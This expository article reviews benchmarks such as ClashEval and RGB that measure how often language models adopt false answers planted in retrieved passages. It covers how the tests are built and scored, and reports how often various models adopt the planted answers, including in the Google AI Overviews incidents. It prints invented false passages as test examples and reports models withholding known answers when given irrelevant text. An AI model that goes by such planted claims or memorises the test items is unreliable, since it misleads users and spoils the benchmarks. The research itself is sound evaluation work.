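# Benchmarks measuring how often language models adopt misleading retrieved evidence

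## Retrieved text, stored knowledge and cases where they disagree

Many AI systems answer questions using documents they find through search, and some of those documents contain errors. Several benchmarks test how language models respond to such errors. The tester gives a model a question and a passage containing a false answer, then counts how often the model repeats that answer. The most informative questions are those the model answers correctly without the passage, because if the model repeats the false answer when given the passage, the passage has made its response worse. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind.

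### Answering from stored knowledge

Language models learn facts, along with their own strategies for solving problems, by training on large amounts of text; developers don't enter them by hand. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic describes these strategies as encoded in the billions of computations behind each word a model writes, where even its developers find them hard to read. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term parametric knowledge for whatever training has encoded in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a model answers from its weights alone, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a fragment of text) without looking anything up. If asked which country the United States fought in the First World War, it gives "Germany"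 the highest probability because of the text it trained on.

Knowledge stored in a model's weights ends at the cutoff date of its training data. Correcting it takes either more training, which is expensive, or direct editing of the weights, which Augenstein warns can unintentionally alter other facts. Users cannot see where an answer came from. When a model has stored nothing reliable on a question, it often produces a fluent guess.

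### Adding retrieved text to the prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed a way round these limits. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search runs first, and the system places the documents it finds in the model's prompt before the model answers. Their version cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One network turned every passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and another did the same for the question. The retriever then picked the five or ten passages whose vectors best matched the question's, and a second model, the generator, received the question and a passage joined end to end. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and passages $z$, one form of the system computes

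$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The factor $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for a passage, which grows with the match between the question and passage vectors. The factor $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the generator's probability for the answer, given the question and that passage. Neither factor measures whether the passage is true. Training favours passages that help the system produce the reference answers, but in use, a false passage that fits the question closely can still get a high weight. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged this gap, saying they expected that no outside source, including Wikipedia, would ever be wholly factual.

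Systems that place several passages in a single prompt have no need of the weighted sum. Wu and colleagues modelled the wording of their own prompt on templates from two popular open-source libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex. With a passage about the First World War filled in, a prompt of this type looks roughly as follows:

```
Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question.

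Context: The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917.

Question: Which country did the United States fight in World War I?
```

The first line tells the model to use the passage. It leaves open what the model should do if the passage is wrong.

Lewis and colleagues also tested how much the retrieved documents affect the answers. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as who the President of Peru was. They ran the questions once with the system retrieving from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once with a 2018 copy, without retraining the model in between. With the matching copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the copies swapped, its accuracy fell to 12% on the 2016 leaders and 4% on the 2018 leaders. This reliance on the documents is useful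 for keeping a system up to date, but it is also the weakness that later benchmarks test, because a system that picks up a new president from a changed page may pick up an invented one in the same way.

Models still use stored knowledge when they are given documents. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the same system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The mechanism that selects one source or the other remains hard to locate inside a model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews two rounds of work on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The first round found heads that promoted either the memorised answer or the one in the context. The second found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly, so turning one of them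 up or down does not reliably steer the model. Researchers can test the behaviour without locating the mechanism by changing the passage and recording the answer.

### Prior answers, conflicts and planted answers

The context is the one or more retrieved passages given to the model with the question. The prior answer is the model's answer from stored knowledge, without any passages. Wu and colleagues write $q$ for the question, $c$ for the context, $r(q)$ for the prior answer and $r(q \mid c)$ for the answer with the context. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context and the prior answer disagree.

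Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalized the idea in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* and gave a method for producing examples in bulk. They took a question $q$, its answer $a$ and a passage $c$ containing that answer, then replaced $a$ throughout the passage with a substitute $a'$ to produce a new passage $c'$. In one of their examples, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Here Taiwan is the planted answer, meaning the wrong answer that the test's author has written into the passage.

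*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. In the second kind, the passages contradict each other, and in the third, the model contradicts itself, which shows when it answers two wordings of the same question differently. A benchmark that plants a single passage tests for context-memory conflict.

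Since the prior answer and the context can each be right or wrong, there are four combinations. The table uses the First World War question again, with Japan as an invented wrong prior answer.

| | Context right: "Germany" | Context wrong: "Taiwan" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior right: "Germany" | No conflict; both sources give the correct answer | Target cell: the model has the correct answer and the passage contradicts it |
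| Prior wrong: "Japan" | Mirror cell: the passage would correct the model | Neither source gives the correct answer |

The benchmarks target cases where the model's prior answer is right and the retrieved text is wrong, and a model fails by adopting the planted answer. In the opposite case, where the prior answer is wrong and the text is right, a model fails by keeping its own answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test containing only the first kind of case. Such a model would be useless for RAG, so ClashEval also includes the second kind, which it would fail.

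In practice, conflicts where the retrieved document is right tend to have a different cause from those where the model's memory is right. Xu and colleagues name outdated memory and misinformation as the main sources of context-memory conflict, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) also gives updated information as a prevalent cause. The newer document is usually right if the world has changed since training, whereas the model's memory is usually right if someone has put a falsehood on the web. The disagreement itself looks the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues found that some proposed remedies made models rely on the context while others made them discount it, because their designers had not separated the two causes.

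Synthetic tests are a poor guide to how often real users encounter these conflicts. Augenstein reports a comparison of synthetic datasets with DRUID, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence from real-world sources. Knowledge conflicts were rare in the retrieved evidence, and the synthetic datasets overstated how much such conflicts influenced models' use of the text. The adoption rate is the share of items with a false passage on which the model gives the planted answer. It therefore measures how a model responds to errors in retrieved text, but not how many errors people encounter.

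### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for users across the United States. Within days people were sharing some very bad ones. One advised mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported for Fortune that another recommended rocks as a source of minerals.

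Both answers had a source on the web. In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rocks answer to satire that a geological software provider had republished on its website. The satire was apparently an article from The Onion, according to Roytburg. Google explained that practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there were hardly any serious pages on the question. The news site Digital Trends traced the glue advice to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment that was plainly a joke.

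The summaries had largely done what Google built them to do. Google said it designed them to show only information that top web results back up, and that this is why they seldom make things up the way chatbots do. The fixes it listed were limiting satire and user-written content, no longer producing overviews for nonsensical queries, and tightening the conditions under which health questions get one. These fixes change what the model receives or whether it answers, but not how it weighs a page against its stored knowledge. Such filtering can fail. In June, Roytburg relayed a report by The Verge that a question about glue and pizza had again produced the glue advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco.

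Without the retrieved pages, the model would very likely have advised against eating rocks, which would put the incident in the target cell. This is a guess, because Google's post did not include the model's answer without those pages. The benchmarks make this comparison by asking the same model the same question with and without the passage.

Reporting from 2026 includes cases that resemble other cells of the table. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes tests by the start-up Oumi on 4,326 searches. AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the benchmark contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. One overview stated that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, directly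 above a news article about it. Another linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Both look like the mirror cell, in which the evidence is good but the answer is wrong, although simply misreading the page could produce the same result.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain recounts publishing an article on his own little-visited website that praised technology journalists for their hot-dog eating and cited a South Dakota contest he had invented. A day later, according to the Miami Herald's article, Google ranked him first among such journalists. Germain's trick shows how easily a false page can get into a model's context. It does not test whether a model gives up a correct answer, because no model could have had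 a correct prior answer about an event that never took place.

### Truth as the standard

The benchmarks treat the true answer as the correct one, whatever the retrieved document states. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. If the retrieved text repeats the popular belief that it does, a model that answers "yes" has followed its evidence faithfully and is still wrong. When they injected such misconceptions into the context, as a deliberate worst case, a standard RAG setup answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. They also caution that a correct final answer alone does not show whether the model noticed the conflict or ignored the passage and recited what it had memorised.

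Other tests reward a model for following a false document. Longpre and colleagues worried about systems that ignore new evidence in favour of old training data, so they consider "Taiwan" the ideal answer to the altered passage. A model that answers "Germany" fails by their standard but passes by that of Wu and colleagues.

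## Building a test: checking what the model knows and planting an error

To build such a test, a researcher chooses questions, asks the model each one without a passage, and keeps or labels the ones it answers correctly. The researcher then writes a false passage for each question and checks that it makes the intended claim. Choices at each step can change the adoption rate by ten percentage points or more. Early studies made different choices from one another, and some concluded that models stick to what they have memorised, others that they accept almost any document.

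### Choosing questions

The questions need short answers that a program can check. Longpre and colleagues ran name-recognition software over existing question sets and kept only questions whose answer was a person, a date, a number, an organization or a location. Knowing the answer's type also lets the program pick a substitute answer of the same type. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes most of its questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from a database of facts, such as who directed a film or what a country's capital is. It also uses StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

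Tests that rely on short answers leave out many kinds of questions. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that its method cannot process "what", "how" and "why" questions, a limitation that may bias the results. These tests therefore show much more about how models handle a wrong name or number than about how they handle a wrong explanation.

### Checking what the model knows

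The usual way to check what a model knows is a closed-book probe, in which the model gets only the question. When Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT on PopQA this way in 2023, it answered 44.6% of the questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, and declined the remaining 11.0%. GPT-4 answered 50.8% correctly. About half the items in a question set like this therefore can't be used to test whether a model abandons a correct answer, because the model didn't give one in the closed-book probe.

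Without a closed-book probe, a model that doesn't know the answer can appear to be deferring to the document. In *Memory vs. Context?*, small models almost never gave the true author of a book when the prompt named a false one. But GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models also named none of the authors correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no correct answer to abandon.

A single correct answer can also be luck. The probe used by Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, is multiple-choice, and one of its example questions asks whether cats prey on fish, with the options yes, no and unknown. A model that picks yes or no at random will be right half the time. Suppose a model really knows a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $g$ of being right.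 The share of lucky guesses among its "known" items is then

$$\frac{(1-k)\,g}{k+(1-k)\,g}$$

If the model knows 60% of the items ($k = 0.6$) and guesses correctly on half of the rest ($g = 0.5$), a quarter of its correct answers are guesses. If it then adopts the planted answer on 50% of the items it knows and 95% of those it guessed, the measured adoption rate will be about 61%. When the model has to write out a name, $g$ is usually close to zero, so very few guesses are counted as knowledge.

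In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put 450 PopQA questions to five models, reminded each model of its prior answer and then showed it a sentence naming a different one. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the sentence's answer on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. Pooling the two groups gives 70.0%, which overestimates the rate for known items by 13 points. Lucky guesses probably behave more like wrong answers, since the model has stored nothing firm in either case. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two groups differed by about two points or less, because these models adopted the sentence's answer more than 90% of the time in both. Guessing therefore distorts the results most for models that more often keep their original answer.

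Asking each question several times removes many of the guesses. If the guesses are independent, the chance of three correct guesses in a row is $g^3$, and in the example above the share of guesses falls from 25% to about 8%. Guesses are independent only if something changes between attempts, such as the wording or the order of the options. A model that infers a film director's nationality from the surname will make the same inference every time, so repetition will not catch it.

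Xie and colleagues used a different kind of repetition. They had each model write a short background text supporting its prior answer, showed it that text as evidence, and asked the question again. They dropped any question whose answer changed, which was 4.7% of PopQA items for ChatGPT and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model of the time. This checks only whether an answer is stable, and the researchers deliberately kept stable wrong answers, reasoning that a model stores those in its weights too.

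Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied a much coarser rule. Their benchmark, RGB, uses 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to test whether models withstand false documents. Most of the six models they tried did badly on these questions even without documents, so they reported results only for models with a closed-book accuracy above 70%. This rule excludes weak models but keeps the questions that the remaining models can't answer. Qwen-7B-Chat passed with 77% in Chinese, so for 23 of the 100 Chinese questions it had no correct answer that a false document could change.

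### Three ways to plant an error

The First World War question shows how the main methods differ. Suppose the true passage reads, "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, after German submarines sank American merchant ships." The passages below are invented examples that all plant the answer "Taiwan".

| Method | What the model might read |
|---|---|
| Entity substitution (Longpre and colleagues) | The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, after German submarines sank American merchant ships. |
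| Documents edited by hand (RGB) | Text from a web search in which a person has changed the answer: The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, after Taiwanese submarines sank American merchant ships. |
| Passage written by a model (Xie and colleagues) | In early 1917 Taiwan's navy began attacking American ships in the Pacific. Congress declared war on Taiwan that April, and American troops fought Taiwanese forces until the armistice. |

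The substitution program replaces "Germany" but misses "German", so the passage still contains a clue to the true answer. A careful editor can fix this by hand, and a passage written from scratch need not contain such clues. None of these methods makes the claim about Taiwan believable, since Taiwan was a Japanese colony in 1917. A coherent passage can still make an absurd claim, so a test has to control coherence and plausibility separately. ClashEval does this for numbers by planting errors of increasing size, and some later benchmarks write the same error in several registers.

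Entity substitution takes little effort and leaves most of the original text unchanged. In the main version, the program draws the substitute at random from answers of the same type in the same dataset. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of substitution by hand. They judged 84% of these random substitutes to fit grammatically, against 98% of the original answers. They identified the substitute as the answer in 82% of the altered passages, and found the right answer in 91% of the originals.

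They tested T5, a model from before the chatbot era, which they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They did not use a closed-book probe. They counted the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, which shows that it could find the answer on the page but not that it had stored it. Their measure was the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

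where $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the substitution and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. Any other answer drops out of the calculation, so $1 - M_R$ is higher than the adoption rate whenever the model gives a third answer. T5 often did: after training on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time.

The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training data and 1.5% on questions whose answers did not. The second figure could equally come from a model that follows its documents or from one that has memorised nothing. Only a closed-book probe could distinguish the two.

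For RGB, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT generate questions and answers that it already knew, then manually verified the answers. They retrieved documents through Google and changed the answers in the text by hand. In the prompt, they warned the model that the documents might contain factual errors and asked it to report any error using a set sentence, then give the correct answer. They scored these reports both by searching for that exact sentence and by having ChatGPT judge the response.

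| | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with false documents | Errors detected: exact sentence | Errors detected: judged by ChatGPT | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 57.14% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 1% | 3% | 33.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 25.00% |

Given the false documents, ChatGPT answered 9 English questions correctly. It therefore missed at least 80 of the 89 questions it had known, despite the warning. This is not an adoption rate, because ChatGPT may have refused to answer some of those questions or given a wrong answer other than the planted one.

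The correction rate is the share of detected errors for which the model then gave the right answer, and it deserves little weight. The three percentages equal 4 out of 7, 1 out of 3 and 1 out of 4, and the denominators match the number of errors ChatGPT judged each model to have detected. If those are the actual counts, one more correct answer would have raised the English rate from 57% to 71%. The low detection rates are much more reliable because each is based on 100 questions.

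Xie and colleagues objected that editing single words produces passages a model can easily recognise as faulty. Instead, for each question, they chose an opposing answer of the same type and asked ChatGPT to write a passage from scratch supporting it. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website as proof, and places the royal palace in Néma. A second program then checked that each passage supported its answer. Of 14,267 PopQA questions, about 7,950 passed all the checks for ChatGPT.

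The models chose between their prior answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". When ChatGPT was given two passages supporting the opposing answer, its memorization ratio was 3.7%, so it switched about 96% of the time. The other seven models had ratios between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA. Some models kept their prior answers more often on StrategyQA, where Vicuna-7B's ratio was 44.9%.

The 96% counts switches to true answers as well as false ones, because Xie and colleagues used the true answer as the opposing one when a model's prior answer was wrong. In one example, the model had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the written passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Retrieval is meant to make a model switch in such cases. ChatGPT had started with almost equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a good part of the 96% may be corrections.

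### Checking the finished passage

A false passage that still contains the true answer is a bad test item, because the model can copy the right answer from it. *FutureBench* (2026) automatically checks that each false passage contains the planted answer and not the true one, and regenerates any passage that fails.

Matching words in this way does not check what the passage means. The substituted First World War passage would pass even though it still mentions German submarines. So would an example from a prompt template in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), which changes "Paris is located on the Seine River" to "Athens is located on the Seine River". *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a large substitution dataset, has the same weakness. According to its documentation, the program does not update pronouns and abbreviations, and it can insert a foreign city into the phrase "born in [City], Illinois".

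Xie and colleagues checked meaning with an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text supports another. They inspected 200 of its judgements by hand and found 99% of them accurate. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* uses a similar filter but notes that the filter is also a language model, so its own stored knowledge may bias it when a passage contradicts a well-known fact. If so, the filter would tend to discard the items that test strong knowledge.

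Human checks suggest that a model rewriting evidence freely can drift from the claim it was supposed to make. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), annotators examined 100 pieces of altered evidence and judged the alteration consistent in 94% of entity swaps but only 88% of broader rewrites. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses an approach between these two methods, in which a model is prompted to replace the answer and any words that depend on it grammatically, and to leave everything else unchanged. That would turn "German submarines" into "Taiwanese submarines" without adding arguments for the false claim.

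### Why the early studies disagreed

In Jeripity Venkata's account of the disagreement, models kept their memorised answers about 47% of the time with substituted passages, but adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time with fluent passages written from scratch. He attributes the difference to coherence. After a substitution, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer, and this mismatch, which a passage written from scratch avoids, makes the passage look implausible.

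The 96% and 47% figures are hard to compare. The 96% is for ChatGPT alone, with two passages and a mixture of true and false claims. Longpre and colleagues don't report a single figure of 47% in their main results. Their ratios range from 1.5% to at least 50%, depending on the questions and model size. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model to 50% or more for the largest.

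Still, there is good evidence that coherence matters. Xie and colleagues tried both methods on the same eight models. With substituted passages, the models tended to stick to their prior answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but with written passages they mostly switched. Because both methods were tested on the same models, differences between models cannot explain that result. But the written passages also gave reasons, and some, like the one about Néma, appealed to an authority. The comparison therefore shows that the method of writing the passage matters, but not how much of the effect comes from removing the leftover clues.

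Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, checked whether false passages contradicted themselves. In their sample, 27.5% of the passages made by substituting a wrong answer into an existing text did, and none of those written by GPT-4 did. One substituted passage said that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond", because the program had replaced only the name of the founder, Roy Raymond. When 35% of the retrieved documents given to GPT-3.5 were false, the model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 22.7% with substituted passages and to 16.0% with those written by GPT-4.

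Written passages therefore misled models more often, but the gap was under seven points. The count of clashes also makes it unlikely that incoherence explains the whole difference. A model that kept its answer on every passage with a visible clash and adopted the passage's answer on all the rest would keep 27.5% of its answers, well short of 47%. This is not a strict bound, because models may pick up on subtler clues than human readers do, such as the Washington Monument in a passage that makes London the American capital.

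The kind of model explains some of the rest. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 kept more memorised answers when they had trained it with less relevant passages, and fewer when every training passage contained the answer. T5 thus kept memorised answers partly because it had been trained with a retriever that often failed. Other systems adopted the substituted answers much more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found only 2–15% memorization in a system that reads many passages at once when the researchers altered all of them. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), GPT-3 updated around 85% of its memorised answers when the prompt included examples of doing so, and kept fewer than models trained specifically for question answering.

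Newer models often adopt a false claim even without a fluent passage around it. Jeripity Venkata placed a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, counting known and unknown questions together. A lone sentence has no surrounding text to contradict it, so these results fit the idea that leftover clues in a passage keep models from adopting the error, but not the idea that a false claim needs a persuasive passage. Jeripity Venkata notes that he did not vary coherence, and that a direct test would run coherent and incoherent passages on the same questions.

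He also found that the planted answers themselves were a second source of resistance. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the planted sentence on 60 items, and in a minority of these the answer was obviously impossible. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Random substitution will produce some pairs like this even when the passage reads smoothly.

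For weaker models, extra text does seem to make a false answer more likely. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models with a one-line false statement and with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage made the false answer more likely in every model, raising its probability by a median of 0.19 (range 0.01 to 0.57). In some models, part of the rise may come from length alone. Inserting an unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of giving the false answer from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate in several models from other families, by as much as 39 points.

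Leftover incoherence therefore seems to cause some resistance, but probably less than the contrast between 47% and 96% suggests. The early studies also differed in their models, the models' training, the number of passages and the items counted, and any of these can change the result considerably.

### When an irrelevant passage suppresses the answer

A model may also fail to give an answer it knows simply because there is a passage in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues took facts that each model had answered correctly in the closed-book probe. They then asked about them again, alongside one to four documents on the same kind of fact about something else. The instruction told the models to combine the documents with their own knowledge. On questions drawn from PopQA, the models nevertheless often chose "unknown":

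| Model | "Unknown" on facts it had answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% |
| o1-preview | 6.1% |

The models could still recall the facts, since each answered "unknown" less than 5% of the time when instructed to state its own knowledge first. The exception in the table, o1-preview, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering, so the problem may be smaller in later reasoning models.

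Xie and colleagues had seen a more extreme form of this in 2023. They used only questions on which a model's answer had proved stable, and gave the model a single irrelevant passage. ChatGPT repeated its prior answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2-7B almost never chose "uncertain" and picked an answer from the irrelevant passage in 92.4% of cases.

This makes a fall in accuracy hard to interpret. Let $r$ be a model's accuracy on known items with an irrelevant passage, and $f$ its accuracy with a false one. Accuracy on known items without a passage is 1 by definition, so the total fall splits into two parts:

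$$1 - f = (1 - r) + (r - f)$$

Only the second part, $r - f$, can come from the false claim. If $r$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.1, accuracy falls by 90 points, but 50 of those would have been lost with any passage. The split is rough, because a model that answers "unknown" when a document lacks the fact may behave differently when the document supplies an answer. RGB has no such baseline for its false-document results, so ChatGPT's 80-point fall in English cannot be split this way.

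A better control is a passage about the right subject that leaves out the answer. Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this by deleting a known fact from a description instead of changing it. The models then relied on their own knowledge in up to 60% of cases, compared with mostly fewer than 10% when the researchers added a false property. *FutureBench* includes this control by giving every question a true, a false and an uninformative passage of matched length.

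## Scoring: what ClashEval counts as failure, and what it found

ClashEval plants errors of many sizes in passages, from a slightly wrong number to an absurd name, and also tests whether models accept a correct passage when their own answer is wrong. Its abstract reports that models override correct prior knowledge over 60% of the time, but that figure fits only two of the six models tested. A second table in the paper gives context-bias figures half as large for the same behaviour.

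### The questions and passages

Wu and colleagues collected web pages and had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, write questions about them. GPT-4o also supplied each question's answer and the excerpt that contained it.

| Domain | Questions | Source | False versions of each passage | GPT-4o correct without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 10 | 57.8% |
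| News | 238 | Associated Press, March 2024 | 10 | 8.8% |
| Years | 200 | Wikipedia | 10 | 54.0% |
| Olympic records | 191 | Wikipedia | 10 | 62.8% |
| Names | 200 | Wikipedia | 3 | 44.5% |
| Locations | 200 | Wikipedia | 3 | 57.5% |

ClashEval gives the total as 1,294 questions, but the six counts add up to 1,278. The overall accuracies it reports match the smaller total.

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin for an overactive bladder, and another asks how many points Paige Bueckers scored in a basketball final. GPT-4o also did much of the filtering. Its check for ambiguity and wrong units left 249 drug questions from a sample of 500 drug pages, and a similar check left 238 news questions from 1,486 articles. For years, names and locations, ClashEval kept only questions whose excerpt appeared word for word in the article, then drew 200 per domain at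 random.

GPT-4o therefore answered questions that it had written and filtered. This does not seem to have helped it much, since with the correct passages it answered 94.1% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus answered 93.9%.

To make the false passages, the researchers multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names and cities, they prompted a model for three replacements, labeled slight, significant and comical. For Miami, these were Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole, and Miameme. They put each false answer into the original text, using GPT-4o to edit the drug and news excerpts because a figure can appear there in several forms.

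The data card in *ClashEval Supplemental Material* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) lists the question, the original and altered passages, both answers, the domain and the degree of change for each record, but no model's prior answers. Anyone testing a new model has to run the closed-book probe again, because different models know different items. Judging by their published accuracies, GPT-4o knew about 597 of the 1,278 questions and Llama 3 about 291. The two models' adoption rates on known items are therefore measured on different sets of questions, and Llama 3's set probably contains fewer obscure ones.

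### Three measures

In the notation introduced earlier, $r(q)$ is the prior answer, $c$ the context and $r(q \mid c)$ the answer with the context. Wu and colleagues define three probabilities:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \Pr\big[\,r(q \mid c)\ \text{right} \;\big|\; c\ \text{right or}\ r(q)\ \text{right}\,\big]$$

$$\text{Context bias} = \Pr\big[\,r(q \mid c)\ \text{wrong} \;\big|\; c\ \text{wrong and}\ r(q)\ \text{right}\,\big]$$

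$$\text{Prior bias} = \Pr\big[\,r(q \mid c)\ \text{wrong} \;\big|\; c\ \text{right and}\ r(q)\ \text{wrong}\,\big]$$

An example in ClashEval about olanzapine, a drug for agitation, shows which answers count. The reference answer for the maximum daily dose is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 without a passage. When the passage gave 30, GPT-4o changed its answer to 30, which lowers its prior bias. When an altered passage gave 45, it answered 45. That error came from the passage, but it does not raise the context bias, because all three measures exclude cases where the passage and the model's original answer are both wrong.

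A test with only false passages would measure only context bias, so a model could get the top score by ignoring every document. If cases in which only the passage is right make up half the weight, a model that ignores every document has an accuracy of 50%, and so does one that repeats every passage.

The weights matter a lot. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) ran ClashEval on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, using 10,942 records as they stood, 89% of which had an altered passage. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero.

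| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All records | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| Without the passage | −43.0 | −44.2 | −42.8 |

Reading the original passages improved the score by almost 130 points. But on the full set, the model scored higher without any passages, because nine in ten were false. Choosing a system by this total would therefore favor one that does not read its documents.

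### The six models of 2024

The main results cover the two kinds of case where exactly one source is right. In the table, the three left columns add up to 100%, as do the three right columns.

| Model | Only prior right: keeps it | Only prior right: gives planted answer | Only prior right: neither | Only passage right: takes its answer | Only passage right: keeps wrong prior | Only passage right: neither |
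|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

The third column is the adoption rate on known items. It is above 60% for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and ranges from 31.3% to 52.9% for the other four models, so "over 60%" is a fair description of the two OpenAI models but not of all six. GPT-4o is only just above 60%. In a separate comparison of one document with five, its rate with one document is 58.2%, and the confidence intervals of these two GPT-4o estimates overlap.

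No model kept a wrong prior answer in more than 7.4% of the cases in which only the passage was right, so nearly all the variation between models came from how they handled false passages. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct passages equally often, about 90% of the time, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often as Opus did. Opus was therefore more selective, not just more suspicious of documents in general, and something about the false passages or its own answers led it to reject them.

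These rates apply to ClashEval's mix of errors, which includes comical names and tenfold overdoses. Leaving out the absurd errors would probably raise the rates, because Wu and colleagues found that models adopt larger errors less often.

### Why the published context bias is half as large

A second table in the same paper gives GPT-4o a context bias of 30.4%, although the model gave the planted answer in 60.8% of the cases in which only its prior answer was right. The two figures describe the same answers with different denominators. GPT-4o's row can be reproduced as follows:

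$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{0.327 + 0.903}{2} = 0.615$$

$$\text{context bias} = \frac{0.608}{2} = 0.304 \qquad \text{prior bias} = \frac{0.041}{2} \approx 0.021$$

The same arithmetic reproduces the figures for all six models to within rounding. The figures in the second table therefore come from pooling the two kinds of case with equal weight and dividing by the total. A model that always repeated the passage would have a context bias of 50%, not 100%.

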